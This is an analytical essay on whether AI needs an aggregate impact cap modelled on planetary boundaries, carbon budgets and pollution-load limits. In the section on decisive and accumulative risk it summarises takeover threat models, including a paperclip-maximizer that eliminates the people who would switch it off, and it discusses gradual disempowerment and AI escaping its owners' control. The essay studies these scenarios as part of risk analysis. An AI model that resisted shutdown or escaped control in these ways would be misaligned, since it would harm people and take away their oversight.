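# Planetary boundaries as a model for capping the total impact of AI

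## How many AI systems can do together what none does alone

A planetary boundary is a limit on humanity's total pressure on one process of the Earth system, such as the climate. Scientists set each limit below the level where the risk of large or irreversible change becomes high. A few researchers now ask whether AI needs a similar limit on its aggregate impact, meaning the combined effect of all AI systems in use.

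Regulators and developers mostly assess AI one system or use at a time. A company tests a new model before releasing it. The European Union's AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk and attaches duties to the riskier ones. Pérez-Ortiz (2026) writes in *Position: AI Must Become Planet-Centered, Not Just Human-Centered* that people who assess AI's wider impact also examine a single task, model or deployment, and that reviews of the field report a lack of methods for anticipating effects that accumulate. Critch and Russell (2023) observed in *TASRA* that most papers on society-wide harm from AI dealt with a single misaligned system, one whose behavior departs from what people want of it. None of this limits the total impact of AI, because the rules allow any number of systems as long as each passes its own test.

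OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). A month later, Alphabet said that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (October 2026). Many people presumably use both, so the figures can't be added together, but each is more than a tenth of the world's population.

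### Four ways acceptable parts make an unacceptable whole

Suppose that *n* AI systems, or *n* uses of the same system, each have an effect of size *e*. Added together, these effects total *n* × *e*. Testing one system can keep *e* small but doesn't limit *n*, so the total can still be large. Critch and Russell give the example of lead in food. The amount in any one meal is too small for the eater to notice, but over time it can damage mental health, and if this happens to enough people, the institutions that depend on them suffer too.

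Something similar may be happening in conversations with chatbots. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, for exchanges that could leave people with false beliefs about reality or lead them to hand over moral judgments and personal decisions to the machine. The most common severe problem, a potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. If the rate were only one in 10,000, and each of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users had one conversation a week, there would be 120,000 such conversations every week. This figure is only an illustration, because the study mostly measured the potential for harm rather than harm itself, and Claude's rate may not hold for ChatGPT. Users also rated the problematic conversations more favorably than average, so customer dissatisfaction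 may not bring the total down.

When harms simply add up, each further contribution does about as much damage as the last. But some systems absorb pressure with little visible change until they reach a threshold, then change abruptly. The LTER Network's *A tribute to the late Virginia Coast Reserve LTER principal investigator* describes an example on the coast of Virginia. Relative sea level there rises by about 2 millimeters a year and the height of the ground changes by centimeters, which is enough to replace one type of ecosystem with another. The scientist the tribute honors held that an ordinary disturbance usually determines when the change happens, as a trigger rather than the underlying cause. This is a problem for reviews that consider one contribution at a time. Whoever adds the last unit of pressure may have done no more than anyone else, so an inspector who looked only at that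 contribution would find nothing unusual.

When systems interact, their total impact may bear no resemblance to *n* × *e*. In the "flash crash" of 2010, stock-trading programs from different companies reacted to one another and took more than $1 trillion off the value of the US stock market within minutes. People later stepped in and reversed the damage. Critch and Russell class the crash as a case of diffuse responsibility because nobody in particular was primarily to blame. Testing each program in isolation would probably have missed the problem, which lay in how the programs responded to each other.

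Finally, *e* and *n* are not independent, because people use more of something when it becomes cheaper or easier. This extra use, called the rebound effect, cancels part or all of the saving from an efficiency gain. Pérez-Ortiz describes the case of self-driving cars. Automation reduces a vehicle's operating emissions by 21 percent on average, through better fuel economy. But it also makes travel easier, which encourages longer commutes and draws passengers away from public transit, and the cars drive some miles empty. Estimates of the resulting increase in household driving range from 2 to 47 percent. A 21 percent saving per mile disappears once driving rises by about 27 percent (0.79 × 1.27 ≈ 1), so emissions would still fall at the low end of that range but rise at the high end. Over the full life cycle, including manufacturing and new infrastructure, self-driving electric cars may emit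 about 8 percent more greenhouse gas than electric cars with human drivers, so a regulator who approved each car for its lower operating emissions could still allow total emissions to rise.

In 1966 the economist Alfred Kahn called this pattern the "tyranny of small decisions". Odum (1982), in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, applied the idea to the loss of prime farmland, acid rain and the mismanagement of the Florida Everglades. In Odum's account, small decisions add up to what is, after the fact, a big one, and nobody at a higher level ever addresses the central question.

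### Decisive and accumulative risk

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has applied this kind of reasoning to existential risk, the possibility of human extinction or of a permanent decline in humanity's potential to thrive. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two hypotheses about how AI could cause such a catastrophe.

The decisive hypothesis concerns abrupt, large-scale events, typically caused by a superintelligent system. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment popularized by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a superintelligence with the goal of making paperclips seizes the world's resources to make more of them and eliminates the people who might switch it off. Under the accumulative hypothesis, a series of smaller disruptions gradually weakens society's resilience, without any such system, until a triggering event causes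 a collapse from which society cannot recover. The Virginia coast example also combined a slow cause with a sudden trigger.

The hypotheses also differ in how harm spreads. A superintelligence would reach into every major system at once. In the accumulative case, many different AI systems each disturb some part of society, such as the labor market or the news, and the disturbances amplify one another where those parts connect. Kasirzadeh stresses that no single AI application need pose an immediate existential threat, and compares the process to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together change the climate. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which sorts AI dangers by their causal features, likewise classifies gradual loss of control as non-linear and caused by many agents.

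Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, synthetic content has made rational public debate almost impossible, and AI surveillance has eroded trust in government. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow the blackouts, and governments that can no longer cooperate drift into war. The scenario does not quite fit Kasirzadeh's argument that a modest shock could bring down a society that has become fragile enough, because a simultaneous attack on three continents' power grids is a large shock.

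Kasirzadeh herself raises the most important objection for anyone who wants to limit aggregate impact, which is that tracking the combined effect of many small disruptions may be impractical, or impossible. She replies that this complexity is a reason to build better monitoring. She proposes a network of oversight bodies, each watching one sector and sharing data with the rest, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. The proposal is sensible, but it does not yet meet the objection, because she leaves it to other work to set values for the thresholds these bodies would watch, and nobody can place a limit safely short of a threshold without some idea of where it lies.

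### Gradual disempowerment

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow path to catastrophe that doesn't require a collapse. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well partly because people deliberately control them, through votes and consumer choices, and partly because these systems need people. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content, and an employer has to offer terms that workers will accept.

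Suppose that AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute for human labor and judgment in nearly every role. The need for people then fades, along with the incentive to look after them. A state that lives mainly on taxes from AI profits, for instance, has little reason to ensure that its citizens have a voice. Those who would rather keep humans in charge come under pressure because competitors who hand more over to AI outperform them. One part of society can't easily rescue another, either. Voters might try to protect jobs through the state, but companies that profit from automation can use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. Eventually, even if no AI system seeks power, people can no longer command resources or meaningfully affect outcomes, and they have no way to reverse this.

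Critics have mostly attacked the last step, from weaker incentives to the disempowerment of everyone. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, argues that the convincing versions of the story either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few humans holding most of the power. If wages vanish, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. People with money will still decide which cultural products succeed. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them, so it is hard to see why they would keep competing until they had lost everything themselves. The essay's guess is that total disempowerment despite well-aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

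The economist Tyler Cowen wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) that humans were never in control, and that he saw no real argument that AI systems would collude against them. He expected "checks and balances forever". In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that the argument for gradual disempowerment doesn't require AI systems to collude or disobey. He argued that anyone who insists on approving every decision loses to a rival who lets an AI system act alone, so ordinary competition erodes human control.

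This argument fully answers the point about collusion. It is weaker against the point about ownership, because it assumes that AI systems will increasingly escape their owners' direct control. Mowshowitz himself adds that assumption to the six claims in the original paper. Still, much of this dispute is about who ends up powerless. If a handful of people came to own nearly everything, that would also be an aggregate effect, and no test of a single model would have detected it.

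A commenter in the LessWrong discussion thread *gradual disempowerment* made the objection more general. The commenter argued that a failure of this kind would be implausible if developers could align each AI system with its designers' intentions at little extra cost, because people with loyal and capable assistants would ask how to avoid disaster and get useful answers. Another participant was torn, because an assistant that faithfully serves short-sighted wishes does not give its users the foresight they lack, and some people would prefer not to hear the warning.

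The Alignment Forum essay points out that a gradual problem is less urgent than a sudden takeover because people have time to study it and respond, with the help of powerful AI. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that the capacity to respond also erodes. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds this too pessimistic. In his view, both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the resistance and conflict that new technologies have always provoked. (Kasirzadeh does allow for temporary recoveries.) The criticism is fair as a point about forecasting, but a binding limit on AI would be one form that resistance could take.

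### A limit on the total, or a limit in each agent

One of two different ways to build such a limit is a cap, which binds the total no matter who contributes to it. Somebody has to decide what to measure, how much is tolerable, and who may use what share. Earth-system scientists have done the first part of that work for nine planetary boundaries, and environmental law offers precedents for dividing limits among polluters. For AI, the measured quantity might be energy, computing power or some effect on society.

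The other way starts with the individual AI agent, a system that takes actions to achieve a goal. Developers would penalize the agent, as part of its objective, for changing the world more than its task requires, a technique called impact regularization. This requires no world authority or agreed total. In the terms used above, it reduces *e* but not *n*, so how well it protects against aggregate impact depends on how large numbers of these agents behave together.

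The analogy between AI and planetary boundaries is recent and has few proponents. Kasirzadeh's 2024 comparison with greenhouse gases includes no numerical limit. In a 2026 paper at a leading machine-learning conference, Pérez-Ortiz wants developers to treat the limits of ecological systems as constraints on the design of AI. The paper proposes a design philosophy and a research agenda, but no cap on what all AI systems do together.

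## How a planetary boundary is set

The Holocene is the geological epoch that began about 11,700 years ago, at the end of the last ice age. People developed farming, cities and large states in its warm and unusually steady climate. In *Planetary Boundaries* (2009), Rockström, Steffen and colleagues asked how far humanity could push the Earth away from Holocene conditions before the risk of drastic change became unacceptable. They identified nine processes that needed a limit and proposed numbers for seven of them.

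Rockström and colleagues built on earlier arguments for environmental limits, such as the 1972 study *The Limits to Growth*, which modeled economic and population growth running into physical limits. But they looked at the processes through which the planet regulates itself, such as the exchange of carbon between air, sea and forests. They left it to societies to decide how to live within the limits.

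### From a process to a number

The first step is to choose a process that helps keep the Earth system (the planet's air, water, ice, land and living things together) in a Holocene-like state. The climate is an obvious candidate. Forests qualify less directly, because they store carbon and recycle moisture, so clearing them makes other parts of the system easier to disrupt.

The researchers then choose a control variable, the quantity they will measure and limit. Rockström and colleagues wanted the one that was, on balance, the most comprehensive, aggregated and measurable. Those aims can conflict. The amount of carbon dioxide (CO2) in the air is easy to measure but leaves out other greenhouse gases. The rate at which species die out reflects the state of living nature much more broadly, but it is so hard to measure that the high end of the 2025 estimate is ten times the low end.

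The next step is to estimate how the Earth system responds as the control variable changes. Sometimes the response includes a threshold. When sea ice melts, for example, it uncovers dark water that absorbs more sunlight and melts more ice, and past some point the melting may sustain itself. In other cases the damage seems to grow steadily, with no sudden jump at the scale of the planet.

Nobody knows exactly where a threshold lies, so the researchers estimate a zone of uncertainty, the range in which it could plausibly fall. The uncertainty arises because scientists understand the thresholds incompletely, complex systems are hard to predict even in principle, and other processes can speed up or slow down the response. Scientists also don't know how long a variable can stay too high before the system tips.

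Finally, the researchers set the boundary at the cautious end of that range, which is the lowest level of pressure at which the threshold might lie. A society less worried about the outcome could choose the midpoint without contradicting the evidence. Rockström and colleagues acknowledged in 2009 that thresholds exist whatever people prefer, but people decide where to put a boundary. They wrote that choosing a "safe" distance from a threshold involves judgments about how to deal with risk.

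The current framework also has a second, high-risk line further along the same scale. *Planetary Health Check 2025* (Sakschewski, Caesar and colleagues, 2025), an annual assessment from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany, calls the range between the two lines the zone of increasing risk. Damage becomes more likely the further a variable moves through this zone, although scientists can't yet describe precisely how the risk grows. Beyond the high-risk line, the probability of destabilizing the Earth system is high, according to the assessment.

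### The climate boundary worked through

Climate change has two control variables. One is the concentration of CO2 in the air, which was about 280 parts per million (ppm) before the industrial revolution. The other is radiative forcing, the total change in the planet's energy balance that human activity has caused, measured in watts per square meter (W/m²). It includes the warming effect of methane and the cooling effect of some air pollution. Rockström and colleagues set the boundaries at 350 ppm and +1 W/m².

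Much of the case for limiting CO2 to 350 ppm comes from the history of the ice sheets. Tens of millions of years ago, the air held far more CO2 and the Earth was largely free of ice. Large ice sheets formed only after the concentration had fallen to 450 ppm, give or take 100. This suggests that the danger zone for losing them runs from 350 to 550 ppm, and 350 is the cautious end. Scientists have since lowered the upper end, where high risk begins, to 450 ppm.

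This inference is rough because an ice sheet that formed at one concentration won't necessarily melt at the same one. Its height and bright surface help keep it cold. The number is therefore better evidence of the range where trouble could begin than of the exact point. Rockström and colleagues described all their boundaries as "rough, first estimates only".

The carbon dioxide concentration has reached a record 426 ppm, according to Thompson (2026), in *9 ‘boundaries’ keep Earth livable. We’ve breached 7 of them*. That is 76 percent of the way from the boundary to the high-risk line of 450 ppm. The concentration rose by 3 ppm between the 2025 and 2026 assessments, and at that pace it would reach the high-risk line in about eight years. Radiative forcing is already at 3.1 W/m², roughly twice its high-risk line of 1.5, according to Globaïa's *A Living Field Guide* (2026), an interactive companion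 to the latest assessment.

The two verdicts differ because the limits on CO2 and on forcing are not the same limit in different units. A standard approximation for the forcing from CO2 alone is

forcing ≈ 5.35 × ln(*C* / 280),

where *C* is the concentration in ppm and ln is the natural logarithm. At 426 ppm this gives about 2.2 W/m², so other human influences must add the remaining 0.9. At 450 ppm it gives about 2.5. A world that had only just reached the high-risk line for CO2 would thus be far past the high-risk line for forcing, unless something else cooled the planet by about 1 W/m². The latest assessment places climate change as a whole in the high-risk zone, so in effect the worse of the two readings decides. Had the researchers chosen to track only CO2, the same planet would be one category better off.

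CO2 passed the 350 ppm boundary in 1987, and nothing dramatic happened that year. The Earth-system scientist Katherine Richardson told Scientific American, as Thompson recalls, that crossing a boundary is "like blood pressure" because a high reading raises the risk of a heart attack but doesn't guarantee one. The 39 years since also show that a planetary boundary becomes a cap only when somebody with authority makes it a binding rule.

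The CO2 boundary of 350 ppm is hard to turn into a rule because it limits how much CO2 is in the air, while people control only how much they emit. Over the past 150 years, land and oceans have absorbed more than half of humanity's greenhouse gas emissions. Sakschewski and colleagues report that this capacity is weakening, so the same emissions will leave more CO2 in the air than before. A regulator who had converted 350 ppm into a fixed emissions allowance would have to keep lowering the allowance.

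### The nine processes

The table below lists all nine processes with the boundaries and readings that Sakschewski and colleagues gave for 2025. The last column shows whether scientists usually think the process has a planet-wide threshold.

| Process | What scientists measure | Boundary | 2025 reading | Known global threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | CO2 in the air; radiative forcing | 350 ppm; +1 W/m² | 423 ppm; +2.97 W/m² | Yes |
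| Biosphere integrity (the variety and health of living things) | Extinctions per million species per year; human use of plant growth, as a share of the pre-industrial total | 10; 10% | 100–1,000; 30% | No |
| Land system change | Remaining forest, as a share of original cover | At least 75% | 59% | No |
| Freshwater change | Share of land with disturbed streamflow; with disturbed soil moisture | 12.9%; 12.4% | 22.6%; 22% | No |
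| Biogeochemical flows (nutrient cycles) | Mined phosphorus applied to cropland; nitrogen fixed for farming (million tonnes a year) | 6.2; 62 | 18.2; 165 | No |
| Ocean acidification | Saturation of surface seawater with aragonite, a mineral in shells and corals | At least 2.86 | 2.84 | Yes |
| Aerosol loading (airborne particles) | Difference in haze between the northern and southern hemispheres | 0.10 | 0.063 | No |
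| Ozone depletion | Ozone in the upper atmosphere (Dobson units) | At least 277 | 285.7 | Yes |
| Novel entities (synthetic chemicals, plastics and the like) | Share of synthetic chemicals released without adequate safety testing | 0% | Above 0% | No |

Six of the nine processes thus have no known global threshold. Rockström and colleagues included them for two reasons. First, they can affect processes that do have one. Clearing land, for example, reduces the carbon that forests store, which makes the climate more likely to cross a threshold. Second, they can tip individual lakes, forests and savannas into a worse state, and enough of these local shifts across the planet would be a global problem.

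Without a threshold, researchers can base a boundary on natural variation, as they did for freshwater. Before industrialization, streamflow was unusually high or low on part of the world's land, typically about 9.4 percent of it. That share varied naturally, and researchers set the boundary at 12.9 percent, the upper end of the variation (the 95th percentile). Crossing the boundary means that rivers have left their historical range, but not necessarily that serious damage has begun.

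Every boundary in the table also depends on the others. Rockström and colleagues calculated each one on the assumption that humanity had not crossed the other eight, but in 2009 they judged that it had already crossed three. The existing numbers may therefore be too generous. A forest weakened by drought stores less carbon, for example, so a level of CO2 that would be tolerable if the other boundaries were respected may not be tolerable now. *Earth beyond six of nine planetary boundaries* (Richardson, Steffen and colleagues, 2023) modeled different degrees of overshoot for climate and land together, and concluded that researchers have to consider such pressures as parts of one system. The framework still has a separate number for each process, which is easier to communicate but doesn't account for these interactions.

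### How the limits have changed

Scientists have revised the framework several times. In 2009 they judged that humanity had crossed three boundaries: climate change, biodiversity loss and the nitrogen cycle. Will Steffen and colleagues published a major update in *Science* in 2015. By then the count was four, according to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Planetary Boundaries*, because land use had joined the list and the nitrogen and phosphorus cycles counted as one process. The update also broadened "biodiversity loss" to "biosphere integrity", which covers how well ecosystems function as well as how many species they contain, and "chemical pollution" to "novel entities".

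Richardson and colleagues raised the count of crossed boundaries to six in 2023, in the first update to assess all nine processes. They also added human use of plant growth as a control variable, reasoning that plant growth supplies energy to the rest of the living world.

In the same year, the Earth Commission, an international group of scientists, published its "safe and just" limits. Pressure that leaves the planet stable can still do great harm to particular people, so the Commission added limits intended to prevent significant harm to people and ecosystems. It considered 1.5 °C of warming safe but only 1 °C just, since many people already suffer from dangerous heat at 1 °C. It also defined minimum access to the essentials of a dignified life, an idea related to the economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut". The Commission has so far covered five of the nine processes.

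The Potsdam Institute has published an assessment every year since 2024. The 2025 edition added ocean acidification as the seventh crossed boundary. The 2026 edition, published in September, again found seven. *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (Sangomla, 2026) reports that four are in the high-risk zone: climate change, biosphere integrity, nutrient flows and novel entities. Land, freshwater and ocean acidification are in the zone of increasing risk. Aerosols and ozone remain within their limits, although the ozone layer's recovery has slowed.

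The count of crossed boundaries has risen from three to four, six and then seven, partly because the planet's condition has worsened and partly because scientists have put numbers on boundaries that had none or changed what they measure. Two of the original nine, chemical pollution and aerosols, had no number in 2009, so nobody could have declared them crossed. The freshwater limit was originally 4,000 cubic kilometers of water use a year, which humanity had not reached. Researchers later replaced it with a limit on the share of land where flows are disturbed, and humanity has exceeded the new limit.

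The most instructive case is ocean acidification, where the boundary is 80 percent of the pre-industrial saturation level. Scientists used to put that level at 3.44, which made the boundary about 2.75. The 2025 assessment raised the estimate for the year 1750 to 3.57, which moved the boundary to 2.86. The 2025 reading of 2.84 was below the new boundary, and so unsafe, but would have been safe under the old one. The revision is legitimate, because if the ocean started from a higher level, people have changed it more than scientists had thought. Still, the finding that humanity had crossed a seventh boundary was due in large part to a better estimate of the past. The margin is also small. Globaïa's *A Living Planet* (2026) lists a 2026 reading of 2.85, less than half a percent below the boundary.

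Comparisons between yearly editions need similar care. Globaïa gives remaining forest cover as 64 percent of its original extent in 2026, up from 59 percent the year before, even though the assessment found that all seven crossed boundaries were getting worse. Forests did not regrow that much in a year, so the researchers presumably revised their data.

Of the original limits, those for CO2, radiative forcing and extinctions are unchanged. The limit on nitrogen fixation has risen from 35 million tonnes a year to 62, and a minimum for forest cover has replaced the limit on cropland. Seventeen years of revision are a good sign that the science responds to evidence, but they would cause problems in a law. A company that had bought equipment to meet a nitrogen limit of 35 could reasonably complain when the limit rose to 62, and its competitors might wait for the next revision before buying their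 own.

### Objections and replies

Ecologists have objected that many processes have no threshold. Montoya, Donohue and Pimm made this objection about biodiversity in 2018, and Hillebrand and colleagues made it about ecosystems more generally in 2020. The dispute covers only some boundaries. *Ecology, ethology, and evolution in the Anthropocene*, a review for biologists, treats the danger of climate tipping points as beyond dispute but notes repeated debate over whether the concept suits biodiversity at a global scale.

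Defenders of the framework reply that it never required every process to have a threshold. Rockström and colleagues said in 2009 that they knew of no threshold for some processes, and they gave reasons to limit those processes anyway. This is a good argument for having a limit but a weaker one for any particular number. Evidence about where a threshold lies constrains the boundary. But if damage just grows with pressure, no natural dividing line separates 75 percent forest cover from 72 percent, and the choice depends on how much damage people will accept. A published boundary can then mislead people by suggesting that harm within it doesn't matter.

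Another objection, made by Nordhaus, Shellenberger and Blomqvist in 2012, is that the framework wrongly treats local problems as global ones. Jessica Weinkle repeated this objection in the Breakthrough Journal, adding that mixing regional and global scales artificially narrows policy options. For example, saving water in a rainy Norwegian city does nothing for a farmer in the Indian desert, so total worldwide water use is a poor guide to what either the city or the farmer should do. A worldwide limit on fertilizer could discourage its use on exhausted soils that need more of it, although the pollution comes mainly from fields that get too much.

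Defenders can answer that local damage adds up, and that nobody proposed to govern rivers by a global number alone. Sakschewski and colleagues present the framework as a complement to local and sector-specific tools. The newer freshwater variable also partly addresses the objection, because it counts the places where flows are disturbed instead of adding up liters. But the critics are right that a global figure can hide local conditions that are better or worse than it suggests. Airborne particles are within their global limit, which concerns only the difference between the hemispheres, but South Asia exceeds the regional limit. A government there that looked only at the planetary result would conclude that it had no problem.

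The most political criticism is that the boundaries present value judgments as science. Biermann and Kim made a version of this criticism in 2020. Weinkle goes further and calls the framework "a vehicle for political messaging" that maintains an appearance of objectivity. She traces it to *Limits to Growth* and to fears of overpopulation that helped justify forced sterilization. She also objects that a small group of institutions both develops the boundaries and supplies the climate scenarios that central banks use to test banks' resilience.

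Some of this criticism is weak. An idea's history has no bearing on whether ice sheets are at risk above 350 ppm, though it can make people wary of how others will use the idea. Weinkle also describes the framework as if the whole system collapses once a variable passes a limit, but the framework includes a zone of increasing risk and processes without a threshold. The concern about concentrated influence is more serious, because if banks and regulators adopt a limit, it matters who chose it and whether anyone outside that group could have chosen differently.

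The 2009 paper answers the central charge well, because it states openly that people set the boundaries and that the choice depends partly on values. Later publications have been less careful. The glossary in *Planetary Health Check 2025* defines planetary boundaries as "the thresholds that keep life on Earth within a safe operating zone", which erases the original distinction between a threshold in nature and a line that people draw short of it. The Stockholm Resilience Centre describes the boundaries as "scientifically defined guardrails". Someone who read only these summaries would not learn that people had to decide how much risk was too much. The critics are right about this, but the fault is in the presentation, and a sentence or two would fix it.

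Choosing the Holocene as the standard is itself a judgment, though it gets less attention. Humans also lived through ice ages, and nothing about the planet makes one climate the right standard. The argument for the Holocene is practical. Billions of people depend on farms, ports and cities built for its conditions, and nobody has shown that a civilization of this size could manage under very different ones. That is a strong reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that every departure from those conditions is harmful. Modern farming already departs a long way from them while feeding more than eight billion people.

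### What makes a boundary workable

The most defensible boundaries, those for climate and ozone, have four things in common. One is a reference state from which scientists can measure change. For CO2 the reference is about 280 ppm, and the Holocene record shows that the concentration stayed close to that level for thousands of years.

Setting a boundary also requires a variable that people can measure reliably and repeatedly. Charles David Keeling of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography began recording CO2 at Mauna Loa in Hawaii in 1958, and scientists still measure it there every day. CO2 mixes through the atmosphere, so a few stations are enough to track the global average. Other variables are harder to measure. Satellites can observe forest cover and soil moisture but not most flows of nitrogen and phosphorus, and researchers have to estimate disturbances of water flow with computer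 models. Sakschewski and colleagues acknowledge that each method has gaps that the others must fill.

The third requirement is a causal model that connects the variable both to the harm and to what people do. Ozone is the clearest example. Chemists worked out that chlorofluorocarbons, the gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which lets more ultraviolet radiation reach the ground. Governments then knew which products to restrict, which they could not have learned from measuring ozone alone. They restricted them in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and the ozone layer is now slowly recovering.

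Fourth, setting a boundary depends on long records, which show how much a variable fluctuates without human interference. The freshwater boundary is set at the edge of natural variation, so it could not be defined without them. For CO2, air bubbles trapped in ancient ice extend the record back hundreds of thousands of years. The record for ocean acidification is thinner. Nobody measured aragonite saturation in 1750, so its level then has to be estimated, and a new estimate was enough to move the boundary.

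Novel entities largely lack all four. Nature contained no synthetic chemicals, so the only available reference state is zero. Industry introduces thousands of new substances every year, far more than anyone can track, and they affect living things in too many ways for a single causal model. New substances also have no long record. Because the researchers could not say how much harm the planet can bear, they set a different type of boundary, which permits no release of synthetic chemicals without adequate safety testing. Sakschewski and colleagues still find the share of untested chemicals difficult to quantify, and they propose to supplement it with indicators that track production, release and effects. They also want assessments to move from judging substances in isolation to considering the combined effects of mixtures.

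AI resembles this process more than it does the other eight. AI systems are also recent human inventions that arrive in large numbers, change quickly and have no natural background level. Setting a boundary for AI as firm as the one for CO2 would first require finding a variable that meets the four conditions, and the likeliest candidates are physical ones such as electricity and water use.

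## How a global limit is divided among those who use it up

The planetary boundary for nitrogen is 62 million tonnes a year, and farming now fixes 165 million. A government can see from those two numbers that the world uses too much nitrogen, but not which farmers should use less. To turn a boundary into a cap, someone has to add up everyone's contributions, compare the total with the limit and decide who must cut back.

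Scientists and regulators already do parts of this job for carbon dioxide, polluted lakes and rivers, and marine mammals. It is generally called cumulative-impact accounting, which means adding up the effects of many separate activities on the same thing and judging the total.

### The carbon budget

A carbon budget is the total amount of CO2 that humanity can still emit before warming reaches a chosen temperature. Unlike the 350 ppm boundary, it limits emissions directly.

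Such a budget is possible because warming is close to proportional to all the CO2 that people have ever emitted. In billions of tonnes (Gt), the relationship is

warming from CO2 ≈ 0.45 °C × (cumulative emissions / 1,000 Gt).

Warming rises in a nearly straight line with total carbon dioxide emissions, partly by luck. Each extra tonne in the air traps a little less heat than the one before it, but oceans and land also absorb a smaller fraction of each tonne as emissions accumulate, and the two effects roughly cancel. A tonne emitted in 1950 therefore uses up about the same amount of the budget as a tonne emitted in 2026.

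Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, calculated the CO2 budget for 1.5 °C. Human activity had warmed the planet by an average of 1.24 °C over 2016–2025, and they expect gases and particles other than CO2 to add another 0.10 °C. That leaves 0.16 °C for CO2. At 0.45 °C of warming per 1,000 Gt of CO2, this allows about 360 Gt, counted from the middle of the decade. People emitted 213 Gt between then and the end of 2025, and the researchers set aside 7 Gt for feedbacks such as thawing permafrost. These rounded inputs leave about 140 Gt. The published figure is 130 Gt from the start of 2026, for an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C.

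The latest estimate, from the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*, is 150 Gt, or less than four years of emissions at the current 43.3 Gt a year. The world kept emitting between the two estimates, so the higher number must come from differences in method or data. A year earlier, according to Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026), the estimate stayed at 130 Gt despite about 42 Gt of new emissions, because human-caused warming had risen less than scientists expected.

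Other uncertainties are even larger. Forster and colleagues note that the budget could be about 200 Gt higher or lower depending on how far countries cut methane and other pollutants, a difference larger than the whole remaining budget. The budget also depends on the acceptable level of risk. For an 83 percent chance of staying below 1.5 °C, Climate Change Tracker gives a budget of only 30 Gt, which the world would have used up during 2026.

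No treaty divides the 150 Gt carbon budget among countries, so a country that emits more than its fair share breaks no rule. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each government chooses its own target, and nothing makes the targets add up to the total. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) attributes this year's projected 0.4 percent fall in fossil emissions largely to the Iran conflict and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, which reduced oil use. Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now offset around two-thirds of the emissions that growing energy demand would otherwise cause. But emissions from land rose by more than fossil emissions fell, mainly because of peat fires and forest degradation in south-east Asia, and took the overall total to a record.

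### A daily limit for a polluted lake

American water law goes a step further and does assign shares. Under the Clean Water Act, states must list the waters that are too polluted to meet their quality standards and calculate a Total Maximum Daily Load (TMDL) for each pollutant responsible. This is the most of that pollutant that can enter the water while still meeting the standard. EPA's *Overview of Total Maximum Daily Loads (TMDLs)*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives the formula:

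TMDL = ΣWLA + ΣLA + MOS.

The first term adds up the "wasteload allocations" of point sources, such as sewage plants, which discharge under a permit. The second adds up the "load allocations" of all other sources, including farm runoff and natural background. MOS is a margin of safety, left unallocated in case the calculation is wrong.

Take an imaginary lake that can absorb 100 kilograms of phosphorus a day:

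| Source | Now (kg a day) | Allocation (kg a day) |
|---|---|---|
| Three sewage plants | 60 | 40 |
| Farm runoff and natural background | 80 | 50 |
| Margin of safety | – | 10 |
| Total | 140 | 100 |

The plants must cut their discharge by a third, which a regulator can require in their permits. The farms are harder to control. According to EPA, reductions from diffuse sources come through various programs, some voluntary or based on subsidies. If the plants comply and the farms change nothing, the lake still receives 120 kilograms a day. To meet the target through permits alone, the regulator would have to cut the plants' discharge from 60 kilograms a day to 10.

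This weakness has mattered in practice. In 2010 the EPA limited the nitrogen entering the Chesapeake Bay, whose rivers drain six states and Washington, D.C., to 185.9 million pounds a year. The states were supposed to have the necessary measures in place by 2025. Sewage plants made large cuts, but the states missed the deadline, mostly because they had not reduced farm pollution enough.

Even the calculation took a long time to become routine. Congress required it in 1972, but the states and EPA did little until lawsuits pushed them to act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Water Act and Pollutant Total Maximum Daily Loads (TMDLs)*.

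### How many whales people may kill

The third system counts deaths. Fishing nets, ships, hunters and naval sonar all kill marine mammals, and a population responds to the sum. In 1994 Congress therefore added a measure called Potential Biological Removal (PBR) to the Marine Mammal Protection Act. It is the largest number of animals that people can remove each year, on top of natural deaths, while still letting the population reach or stay at a healthy size. The formula is

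PBR = minimum population × half the maximum growth rate × recovery factor.

If a population has at least 1,000 animals and can grow by at most 4 percent a year, and the recovery factor is 0.5, the limit is 10 deaths a year from all human causes together. This is the population size times half the maximum growth rate times the recovery factor, or 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.5.

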